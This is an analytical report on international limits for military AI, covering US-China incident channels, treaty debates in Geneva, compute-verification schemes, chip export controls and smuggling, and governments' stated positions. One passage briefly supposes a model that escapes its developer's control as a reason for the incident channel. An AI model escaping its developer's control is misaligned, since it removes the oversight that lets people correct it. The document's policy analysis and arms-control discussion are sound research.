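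A reported near miss shows why a channel might be useful. On 18 September CNN reported, citing four sources, that American special operations analysts had used a chatbot in the spring to assess a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The resulting report wrongly stated the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and troops were ready to board when a senior analyst reread the report and the operation stopped. The Chinese news site Huxiu, which relayed the story, suggests the incident led to the channel, but neither government has confirmed this.

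A hotline probably would not have prevented the boarding. Officers who believed the report would not have wanted to warn Beijing that they were about to search the ship. The hotline would have been more useful an hour later, when American officials would have had to explain that the boarding was a mistake and not the start of a blockade.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the American side. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said in November that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models. His description suggests that the channel is mainly for incidents involving the models themselves, such as one that escapes its developer's control. A collision between two uncrewed boats would more naturally go through the military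 channels.

The governments have published very little about how the incident channel will work. Two days before the Shenzhen summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not explain who would staff it or what would follow an alert. Huxiu adds that the two sides had not settled who decides whether an incident is serious enough to report. They also use different names for the technology, with the White House text referring to "SI incidents" and the Chinese text to "AI incidents" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

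American and Chinese military officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November and agreed that practical communication measures were important, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). But in mid-November, talks on a memorandum to prevent military incidents were moving slowly because of divisions within the American government, according to a *South China Morning Post* report cited in Церковный's *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (2026). After Shenzhen, Bessent announced the leaders' understanding on human involvement in military decisions, but neither government appears to have said since that the incident channel is operating.

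### Do such measures replace binding limits?

Some supporters of a treaty fear that modest measures make stronger ones less likely. A government that has endorsed a declaration can claim to have acted, and diplomats have limited time. Blanchard, in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, describes policymakers who expect narrow steps to prevent serious regulation later.

The American record gives some reason for concern that voluntary declarations displace a treaty. The United States promoted its declaration in 2023 while opposing a treaty on autonomous weapons, and it still favoured voluntary norms in November 2026, when the Geneva talks ended with a mandate to "elaborate" an instrument. But in February 2026 it had also declined the voluntary commitments at A Coruña. By then it was avoiding both kinds of commitment, so it is hard to blame the declarations for the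 lack of a treaty.

One argument for discussing less ambitious measures first is that this helps governments develop the shared terms that binding limits need. *Arms Control Tomorrow* (Bugos 2023) puts definitions, norms and crisis hotlines in the first five years and formal agreements in the next ten or more. Lawfare similarly argues that without agreed rules of conduct, governments lack the language to accuse each other of violations.

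Some wording has spread this way. The United States included the 2022 joint paper's promise on "informing and executing" nuclear decisions in the first version of its declaration, in February 2023. It dropped the promise from the November version, then endorsed it again in Seoul along with about 60 other states. But the American and Chinese leaders chose narrower wording in 2024.

Cyber weapons are a discouraging precedent. Horowitz and Scharre note that governments have held several competing sets of talks on codes of conduct for cyberspace without much success. They also warn that democracies, which are more likely to keep their promises, could be at a disadvantage if they held back weapons because of a code their rivals ignored.

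The case for starting small is stronger for incident agreements than for declarations. The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement was binding, so its rules were never a voluntary substitute for something stricter, and it didn't stop Nixon and Brezhnev from signing the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty at the same summit. The incidents agreement also gave officers on both sides years of practice in examining evidence of a breach and arguing about it calmly. Governments would need that practice to enforce a treaty on autonomous weapons, and they can't get it from a declaration that nobody could be caught breaking.

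## Computing power and models: limiting what AI is built from

Software is hard to count, but the chips behind the strongest AI models are physical objects with serial numbers. Training one such model takes tens of thousands of these chips running for months. A government could therefore limit AI by limiting compute, the processing power used to train and run models, which is usually counted in chips or arithmetic operations. Such a limit would apply to AI in general, so it challenges the view that nothing about an enabling technology can be counted.

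*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a chip supply chain that depends on very few companies. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Only three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the fast memory. Inspectors at a handful of factories could therefore see nearly every new AI chip before its first sale.

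Fujimoto and Benz object that AI lacks the physical measurements used in nuclear inspections. Computing power is a partial exception, because inspectors can count chips and measure a building's electricity use. They can learn from this how much computing goes on there, but not what it is for.

### How a compute limit would work

The first detailed design came from Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist then at Harvard. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way for governments to check that nobody has secretly trained a very large model. With the declarations that later proposals add, the system would work roughly as follows:

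1. Factories register each AI chip by serial number, and owners report every sale.
2. Owners declare their data centres and the chips in each one.
3. At random moments, built-in software on each chip copies the part of the model in its memory and saves a hash of the copy.
4. The developer keeps a record of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
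5. Inspectors choose chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for tampering and collect the hashes.
6. The developer shows which training run produced each hash, and the two sides check the record by repeating parts of the run. A genuine record reveals how many operations the run took.

The inspectors would not need to see the model or its training data. They would not even need to enter the data centre, because the owner could remove the storage from a server and send the rest to a neutral site.

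Inspectors also wouldn't need to check every chip, since one chip is enough to expose a forbidden run. Shavit assumes a world with 10 million AI chips, each three times as fast as Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip from 2022. A developer would need about 1,300 of them, or one in 7,800, to complete 10²⁵ operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) in 30 days. Inspectors who checked 19,000 random chips a month would have about a 90 percent chance of finding at least one used in the run. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, checking the required 232,000 or so would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

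A run 100 times larger would involve 100 times as many chips, and two or three inspectors could catch it. Catching smaller runs takes far more inspectors, which is one reason compute proposals concentrate on the largest models. The calculation also assumes a complete register, because inspectors can't sample a chip that isn't listed.

### Which parts exist

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes six largely independent ways to check large-scale computing. Three rely on technology (security features in the chips, taps on the cables between them, and sensors that measure things such as power use). The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies, and governments could start using these fairly soon. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined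 state could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress.

| Part of the system | State of development |
|---|---|
| Tracking new chips from the factory | Feasible with so few manufacturers, but no international register exists |
| Finding large data centres | Researchers already do it with satellite images and public records |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Could start soon, but their effectiveness is unclear |
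| Logging on the chip | Some of the security features exist, but the full system is a design |
| Cable taps and power sensors for inspectors | Designs |
| Proving that a training record is genuine | Unsolved research problem |

One unsolved problem is distinguishing model training from the other work AI chips do, such as climate modelling. Shavit found no straightforward way for a chip to detect the difference, so some chips would have to be exempt from logging. Many older chips also lack the security features that logging needs.

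Finding undeclared chips may be harder still. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but located the data centres for only 15 percent of the total. Epoch looked only for large sites, and further work could trace many more chips, but Koopmanschap and Barten still expect about a million to remain unaccounted for, enough for a very large hidden data centre.

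Satellites are useful for finding only large data centres. A data centre with about 10,000 H100s uses 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. One with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling units as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. One image-recognition program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample but missed all four smaller ones. A state trying to hide a site could probably conceal a larger one.

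### American export controls

No treaty limits compute. The controls actually in force are export controls, with which one government limits what foreign buyers can get.

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, though its policy has changed direction several times. In January 2026 it relaxed the rules for some chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows officials to consider these exports case by case, subject to a 50 percent volume cap, outside testing, customer checks and a requirement that the end use be non-military.

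Chinese companies could also rent chips they were not allowed to buy. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export. A Chinese developer could therefore train a model on American chips in another country without a licence.

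A new rule narrowed this gap on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The bureau argues that this computing power could help those countries develop weapons of mass destruction, better conventional weapons and cyber operations. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products.

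The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H100 chip scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. That is far too few for satellites to detect reliably, so enforcement will depend on sellers and data centres checking their customers. The rule counts the chips in linked data centres together, but a customer might still stay under the threshold by renting smaller amounts from several unconnected ones.

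The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the United States sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Sales to companies with American parents are exempt if the exporter reports them.

The same rule removed an American control on the models themselves. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* had introduced export controls on the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of some advanced closed models. The Trump administration never enforced the framework and has now formally withdrawn it.

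### Smuggled chips

Restricted chips have reached China in large numbers. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), written for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that China has obtained more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips. That is as much power as 150 data centres of the smallest size satellites can reliably detect. At one kilowatt per chip, it would be about 1.5 million H100s, but newer chips use more power, so the real number is probably lower.

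Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and a company called Megaspeed, and says some of those chips may have gone to China.

The November rule has not ended the trade. Stan (2026), in *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale*, reports that sales of Nvidia's newer B300 surged after the rule came out. A vendor in Shenzhen said he also sold chips to Russians and Iranians.

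Even leaky controls can make chips scarcer. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that the black-market price of a rack of B300s had risen to $2.8 million shortly before the rule. Nvidia was also limiting how much computing power its overseas partners could rent to Chinese customers. Tighter supply probably explains part of the price, but so does growing demand for AI.

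Smuggling would also cause problems for a later treaty. Companies that obtained chips illegally would have good reason not to register them, so a register would be incomplete from the start.

### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its list of prohibited and restricted exports. According to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report in the state newspaper Global Times, the strictest proposals would ban exports of core technology for AI agents that serve national defence and for large models trained on sensitive national data. They would also cover some methods for designing AI chips with stacked components.

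The exemptions are broad. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft also exempts technology that developers have already made public in open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. So a foreign army could still download a published Chinese model, or perhaps use a newer one over the internet if the provider allowed it.

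The list was still a draft in October, but China had already begun to require advance registration for some transfers, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026).

American controls are meant to keep chips from China, and Chinese controls are meant to keep some of China's own technology at home. Neither country's controls limit its own armed forces. The American rules could still help prepare for an agreement, because they make companies keep track of who owns advanced chips and who uses them.

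### What a training threshold would catch

Epoch AI estimated that the American company xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train its Grok 4 model, released in 2025. Training the leading models of 2026 probably took more, but their developers rarely publish figures.

A model that recognises vehicles from a drone needs very little computing power to train by comparison. A small image-recognition network performs about 9 billion operations on each picture. Training roughly triples this to 27 billion, because the computer also has to work out how to adjust the network. A standard public training set has about 118,000 pictures, and a developer might go through all of them 500 times. The full training run would then take about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations.

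Grok 4 therefore took about 300 million times as much compute as the drone model. At an H100's top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, a single chip could train the drone model in 27 minutes but would need about 16,000 years for Grok 4. (Real training is slower than this for both.)

Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals that would prohibit training above a fixed amount of compute. One sets the limit at 10²⁴ operations, another at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. Grok 4 would exceed the first two limits but not the others. The lowest threshold in any of the proposals is 10²² operations, at which monitoring would begin. A drone model could take a thousand times more compute than the one described above and still fall below that threshold.

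The table applies the limit of 10²⁵ operations to several military uses.

| Military use | New training needed | Would the limit catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising vehicles from a drone | About 10¹⁸ operations | No |
| Letting a munition attack without waiting for its operator | None | No |
| Adapting a published language model to sort intelligence reports | About 4 × 10²⁰ operations | No |
| Building a new leading model for military planning or cyber operations | 10²⁶ operations or more | Yes |
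| Running thousands of copies of an existing model | None | No, though a limit on data centres might |

The third row is based on training a model with 70 billion weights on a billion tokens (words or parts of words) of new text, at six operations per weight for each token.

A training threshold would therefore miss most of the autonomous weapons under discussion in Geneva. Supporters of compute limits generally accept this. Shavit names image recognition for drones as a danger that his system would not cover, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military uses. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* excludes small amounts of compute to keep verification affordable and avoid burdening people who are unlikely to contribute to the risks.

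### Objections to compute limits

Developers have already published the weights of many capable models. Shavit accepts that anyone with a model's weights can copy them undetectably and run the model on consumer hardware. For unpublished models, Baker and colleagues suggest encrypting the weights so that only monitored chips could use them, but this could not recall models that are already public. A compute limit could still slow the development of the next generation of models, which matters to armies because their advantage depends on having better models than their enemies. It would do much less to stop an armed group that needs only a published model to plan an attack.

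Training a model to a given level of ability also takes fewer chips over time. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 100,000 chips to develop today, and the number falls by two-thirds each year. After two years it would take about 11,000 chips, close to the smallest number that satellites can reliably detect, and after four years about 1,200. Governments could keep lowering the threshold, but they would then have to monitor more companies and find much smaller hidden sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail before the rest of the system does.

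Shavit replies that the most worrying models may be those at the frontier, where developers keep using more compute. That is a good reason to monitor the largest training runs, but other states could still develop the same abilities more cheaply a few years later. A compute limit may therefore delay them by only a few years, less time than the Geneva talks have already taken.

Military data centres are a more immediate obstacle. An army's AI training records could reveal which enemy radars it has recorded or which aircraft it can recognise. But if a treaty exempted military sites, a government could move forbidden training there. Koopmanschap and Barten do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

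Sending servers to a neutral site would protect some secrets, but the army would still have to disclose how many chips it owned. Governments could instead agree on a ceiling for chips at military sites and let inspectors count them, much as New START inspectors counted warheads without seeing their design. This would limit the size of the models an army could train by itself, but would not reveal what the models were for. But the ceiling would have little effect if the army could use a civilian company's data centre, as armed forces that buy commercial models effectively do.

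A serious limit would therefore have to cover civilian data centres, and civilian companies would bear most of the burden. Baker and colleagues note that American export controls already affect harmless uses along with military ones. A hospital group in Brazil that wants to buy advanced chips may now have to apply for a licence because smugglers might use the same route.

A high threshold would reduce the burden, because inspectors could leave most companies alone. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts. Shavit, like Baker and colleagues, suggests that verification could replace some sweeping bans. If the United States could check what a Chinese company did with American chips, it might be willing to sell more of them. But the United States would have to give up some of the advantage it gets from denying China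 the chips, and China would have to let foreigners monitor its data centres.

Compute limits are more promising for large-scale military AI. A state that wants its own leading model for planning or cyber operations has to train it in a large data centre. Teams of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, also need many chips to run. If each agent's model applies 100 billion weights to each token, at two operations per weight, and produces 50 tokens a second, 10,000 agents would need 10¹⁷ operations a second. That would take 100 H100 chips at top speed, but chips usually run far below top speed when generating text, so a realistic number might be several hundred to a thousand.

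A thousand chips need a proper data centre, which the model on a drone does not, but satellites can't reliably identify a data centre that small. Running a model also requires much less communication between chips than training one, so an attacker could spread the agents over several sites. A hundred such teams of agents might need up to 100,000 chips, which Koopmanschap and Barten think would be difficult to hide. A compute limit could therefore make it hard to prepare a very large cyber campaign in secret, but a government could still run a smaller one from a few ordinary-looking buildings.

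## Whether calling AI an enabler serves to avoid limits

Those who call military AI an enabling technology can conclude either that states should limit something narrower, such as a single use or the chips AI runs on, or that states should not limit military AI at all. Critics suspect that some governments prefer the second conclusion because they want to avoid restrictions, and that they cite the breadth of the technology as an excuse.

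Diplomatic records seldom reveal a government's motives, but they do contain the reasons it gave, its votes and its changes of position. Readers can therefore check whether those reasons would justify what the government did.

### What the critics say

Most critics accuse governments of delay. Before the November 2026 review conference, Stop Killer Robots (2026) argued that more than ten years of discussion had given states a good understanding of the problem and a text to start negotiating from. If so, a government that asks for several more years of discussion is buying time. After the conference, Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, called the result a "damp squib outcome that threatens human control and human life" (quoted in Løvold).

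Delay may also help decide the outcome. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports campaigners' warnings that battlefield practice could shape the rules if governments do not. Similarly, the political scientists Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss argued in 2018 that what armies routinely do with autonomous weapons can come to define what other governments accept as normal.

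The campaign group Article 36 (2023) criticised a joint paper, submitted by the United States and supported by Britain, for defining autonomous weapons as those that engage targets "with lethal force". The group argued that any weapon can kill, so "lethal" does not identify a type of weapon. A government could use such wording to support rules on autonomous weapons while keeping some of its own outside them. The definition drafted in Geneva largely avoids this problem because it does not require a weapon to kill.

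None of these critics directly disputes the premise that AI is an enabling technology. Showing that governments use this premise as an excuse to avoid limits would require evidence that they rely on it and still object to proposals narrow enough to be consistent with it.

### The American objection to resolution 80/58

The General Assembly adopted resolution 80/58, on military AI in general, on 1 December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, with Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States against. The resolution urged states to address the opportunities and risks of military AI and arranged three days of talks, held in Geneva the following June, but it did not set any limits.

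The United States' *Explanation of vote*, from the committee stage in November, nevertheless states that the Trump administration will "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". It warns that the resolution could lead to a regime with "centralized control over a critical technology" and over American forces. It also says that trying to determine the future of AI at the UN would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation.

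This statement comes closest to the enabler premise in the phrase "critical technology". So many activities depend on AI that a world authority in charge of it would have power over all of them, and a government can reasonably refuse to create such an authority. But three days of talks could not create one. The statement also doesn't consider whether a rule on a single military use would be acceptable.

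The United States said it welcomed "engagement with nations on this topic outside the UN". But at the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, which was not a UN meeting, it declined to endorse even a voluntary document. It has since dealt with China directly, though, so the offer had some substance.

The enabler premise cannot explain the American vote, because the United States voted for a similar resolution in 2024, as Klare notes. AI was just as general a technology then, but the country had a different president. The new one objected to any UN involvement in AI. In February 2026 the United States and Paraguay cast the only votes against a 40-member scientific panel on AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026). The panel studies AI and has no power to limit it.

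### Other governments' statements

In September 2026 Russia told a meeting preparing for the review conference that it saw no "convincing arguments" for "preventive additional restrictions or prohibitions" on autonomous weapons. According to the automatic transcript published by the United Nations, Russia argued that international law already applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that autonomous weapons could help armies comply with it. It did not argue that AI was too general to limit.

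Russia does want the UN to discuss civilian AI. In November a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, and the draft left out military uses, as Церковный reports. The omission is weak evidence that Russia was protecting its armed forces, because the draft went to the committee for economic questions, which does not deal with disarmament.

Türkiye rejected the Geneva experts' work as a basis for a binding treaty and preferred a document that recorded where states agreed. It gave no reason based on the nature of AI, but it exports armed drones and so has a commercial reason to be cautious.

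India came closest to the premise that AI is an enabler. It said rules should not impede "legitimate research, development and peaceful use of emerging technologies" and warned against stigmatising them. But it also called the experts' text a "strong and carefully balanced foundation" and asked for enough time to keep discussing it.

Israel abstained on the 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch (2024), and voted against the 2025 one. The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* lists Israel with Russia and the United States among the opponents of the November talks.

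Governments that oppose new limits could argue that AI is too broad to define, that existing law already covers it, that limits would sacrifice its benefits, and that nobody could verify compliance.

### Definition

The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI describes AI as a "catch-all term" for techniques that let machines solve problems that once required human thought. A treaty banning AI from armed forces would therefore be far too vague, and the enabler premise is right on this point. But a rule on one use of AI can define that use instead. The Geneva experts, for example, defined autonomous weapons by what they can do, without needing to mention AI.

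The State Department told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was too early to negotiate a binding treaty, and pointed to basic disagreements among states. In a 2024 submission to the UN, the United States wrote that states had reached different views about the outcome because they had not agreed on which weapons they were discussing. The experts reduced this obstacle in September 2026 by agreeing on a definition. The ICRC (2026) had called the July version "workable and principled", and the American delegate praised the final one as "flexible and clear".

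Two months later the United States still opposed a binding treaty. The lack of a definition was evidently not the deciding reason for its opposition, although the United States had always had other conditions and Türkiye had stated on record that it regarded this definition as merely descriptive.

### Existing law

The premise that AI is an enabling technology partly supports the argument from existing law. Humanitarian law regulates attacks whatever technology armies use, and electricity, also an enabling technology, has no separate law of war. An army that bombs a market breaks the same rule whether a person or a program chose the target.

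But states have often added specific rules to general ones. They banned anti-personnel mines although humanitarian law already prohibited indiscriminate attacks, and blinding lasers although it already prohibited causing unnecessary suffering. The United States, Russia, China, India, Britain and Israel have all accepted the laser ban, so they evidently do not believe that general law always makes a specific rule unnecessary.

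What counts as "existing law" also differs from one government to another. Türkiye reminded the Geneva meeting that it had not joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which contains many of the detailed rules on attacks. It said that accepting the experts' text did not mean acknowledging that the rules in it bound every state. The United States, India and Israel are not parties to that protocol either. India (2025) explained that it voted for resolution 80/58 on military AI but abstained on two of its paragraphs because it does not accept obligations under human rights law in armed conflicts.

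The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Crunch Time on Killer Robots* (2023) argues that states' disagreement over whether the law is adequate shows "dangerous confusion" about how it applies. That goes a little too far, since two governments can read a rule the same way and still disagree about whether it is enough. The differences over the 1977 protocol are better evidence of confusion, because they concern which rules bind which states.

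The United States accepts that the law needs explaining. In September it said the experts needed more time to work out how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. On 4 November it proposed five more years of work on a non-binding agreement, according to Edwards. It argued that states could adopt and update such an agreement faster than a treaty. That is a good reason to make technical standards non-binding, since they may need revising every few years, but a weak reason to do the same with basic prohibitions such as the laser ban.

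A government that thinks existing law is enough should have little objection to writing that law down. Brazil complained in September that the experts' final report "fell short of recognizing obligations derived from existing IHL" (international humanitarian law). Its main example was the prohibition of weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. If Brazil is right, states that cite existing law as a reason to reject a treaty would not agree to restate one of that law's most relevant rules.

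### Civilian and humanitarian benefits

An enabling technology has many good uses, and a clumsy rule could obstruct them. The Geneva text covers only weapons. India's concern about peaceful research would be serious if a treaty instead restricted image recognition itself. A treaty limited to weapons might still make companies nervous about selling dual-use parts. Listing permitted purposes, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for toxic chemicals, could reassure them.

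The American argument is mainly about benefits in war. The United States' *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020) described finding ways to use this technology for humanitarian and security benefits as a principal challenge. The November paper goes further, stating that experience with autonomous functions shows their appropriate use can reduce risks to civilians, and that the need for new prohibitions on autonomous weapons has not been established.

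The claim about risks is plausible for some weapons. A missile that breaks off its attack when a bus drives into view is safer than one that cannot. But this benefit is a reason to permit or even require that function, not to permit every other use of the same technology. A ban on weapons that hunt people would not prevent anyone from building a missile that can break off its attack.

The final report in Geneva dropped the standards of reliability and predictability, reportedly under American and Russian pressure. This makes the humanitarian argument for autonomous weapons harder to accept. An army would have to show that a weapon is reliable and predictable to show that it protects civilians, so a government confident of the benefits had good reason to keep both standards.

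### Verification

The enabler premise supports the argument about verification more than the other three. The same drone can carry out a permitted attack or a forbidden one, and outsiders may be unable to tell which. Yet the United States, Russia and India did not mention this problem in their September statements. Türkiye came closest, by insisting that nothing in the report required it to share source code.

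They may have a good reason for their silence, because the argument would also count against existing law. Outsiders can't inspect a munition's software to check that it distinguishes soldiers from farmers, yet governments don't consider the duty to distinguish them pointless. A government that relies on humanitarian law to control autonomous weapons already accepts rules that others can verify only partly, and often only after an attack.

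A ban on an autonomous mode is very hard to verify, but a limit on the size of armed drones or on how close an uncrewed boat may come to a warship is much easier. This is an argument for choosing limits that others can observe. The United States has also accepted promises it cannot verify when it wanted them, including China's promise about the decision to launch nuclear weapons.

### The case for the defence

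The scholars who developed the enabler premise used it to look for better limits. Horowitz and Scharre later proposed an incidents agreement, and Lamberth and Scharre favoured limits on particular military uses.

The think tank CNAS, which published the incidents proposal years later, told the Geneva experts in its *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) that bans based on the current state of technology "make little sense". It suggested that sensors that help a car avoid pedestrians might one day help a weapon avoid civilians. But it also urged states to consider what role people should have in decisions to kill, which is close to what the experts eventually wrote rules about.

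Governments can also have honest reasons for caution. American officials feared that a treaty would hobble the countries that complied with it, as Breaking Defense reported in 2023. States near Russia seem to have had a similar worry. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine all abstained on the 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons, and it is hard to believe that all six were protecting an arms industry. Several of them later left the Mine Ban Treaty, which Russia had never joined. (Of the six, only Poland abstained again in 2025.)

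Singapore hopes for binding rules, but it said in September 2026 that a treaty without the states most capable of building these weapons would "hardly be considered effective". This objection is hard to dismiss because a treaty negotiated outside the CCW would probably lack the United States and Russia.

This argument is less persuasive against negotiations inside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where Russia would have had to approve the text. A CCW protocol also generally binds its parties only in their relations with each other, so a state that joined would not have to apply it against an enemy that stayed out. But the enemy might join and cheat, and an army that had stopped developing a weapon could not quickly get it back.

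The fear of vague rules also doesn't fit what happened in Geneva. A state with that fear would want exact terms and could have insisted on them in negotiations. But the final report dropped requirements that engineers could have tested, which left more to interpretation. A government might still refuse to negotiate because it expects to be outvoted later in another forum, as happened with land mines. That would be a rational reason to stall, but it is unrelated to AI being an enabling technology.

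### A test of good faith

If a state calls AI an enabler and rejects general limits on military AI, one can test its sincerity by asking whether it accepts any specific limit. A state that believes the premise should be wary of broad rules but more open to narrow ones, while a state using it as an excuse will object to both.

The table applies this to five governments. The United Nations summary of the 2025 votes lists only the states that voted against a resolution or abstained, so "not opposed" means a state did neither.

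| State | Military AI in general (resolution 80/58) | Autonomous weapons | Nuclear launch decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | Against the 2025 resolution; wants non-binding rules | Pledges in 2022 and 2024, and a statute; against resolution 80/23 |
| Russia | Against | Against the 2024 and 2025 resolutions; sees no need for new limits | No known pledge; against resolution 80/23 |
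| China | Not opposed | Abstained in 2024 and 2025; supports developing rules by consensus | Pledge with the United States in 2024; abstained on resolution 80/23 |
| India | In favour | Abstained in 2024, not opposed in 2025; wants more discussion | No known pledge; abstained on resolution 80/23 |
| Britain | Not opposed | Not opposed in 2025; did not join an October 2026 call for negotiations | Pledges in 2022; against resolution 80/23 |

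Russia has the worst record on accepting limits. It has rejected both the general resolution and new limits on autonomous weapons, and it has made no known promise about AI and nuclear launches. It joined the consensus on the experts' report, but only after the text had become much weaker. Still, Russia hardly uses the premise that AI is an enabler. It openly says that it sees no need for new rules, so the charge that it uses the nature of the technology as an excuse does not really fit.

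The American record is mixed. The United States has accepted a specific limit on AI in nuclear launches, a decision few of its leaders would want to leave to a machine anyway. On autonomous weapons, where it could lose more from a limit, it accepts only non-binding rules based on existing law. It also restricts other countries' access to advanced chips, so it evidently believes that governments can control some of what AI is built from.

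China formally passes the test. It made the nuclear pledge, and in 2022 it proposed banning autonomous weapons that it called unacceptable. A weapon counted as unacceptable only if it was lethal, ran without any human control from start to finish, could not be switched off, killed indiscriminately, and changed its own behaviour through learning. Few armies would want such a weapon. A state can therefore pass the test by accepting a limit that covers nothing it plans to build, so the test has to consider what the state would give up under the limit.

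Britain's position is harder to interpret. It welcomed the experts' report and said it wanted further progress. But it did not join the 50 states, including France and Germany, that called for negotiations on 22 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a summary of a *Guardian* report. Britain may have expected the proposal to fail and preferred to keep Washington in the talks.

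India and Britain did the opposite of what the enabler premise would predict. Neither opposed the broad resolution on military AI, yet both were reluctant to commit to binding rules on one type of weapon. This is probably because the resolution only arranged talks, while a treaty on autonomous weapons could restrict what their armies buy. The breadth of a proposal seems to have mattered less to these two governments than how much it might restrict them.
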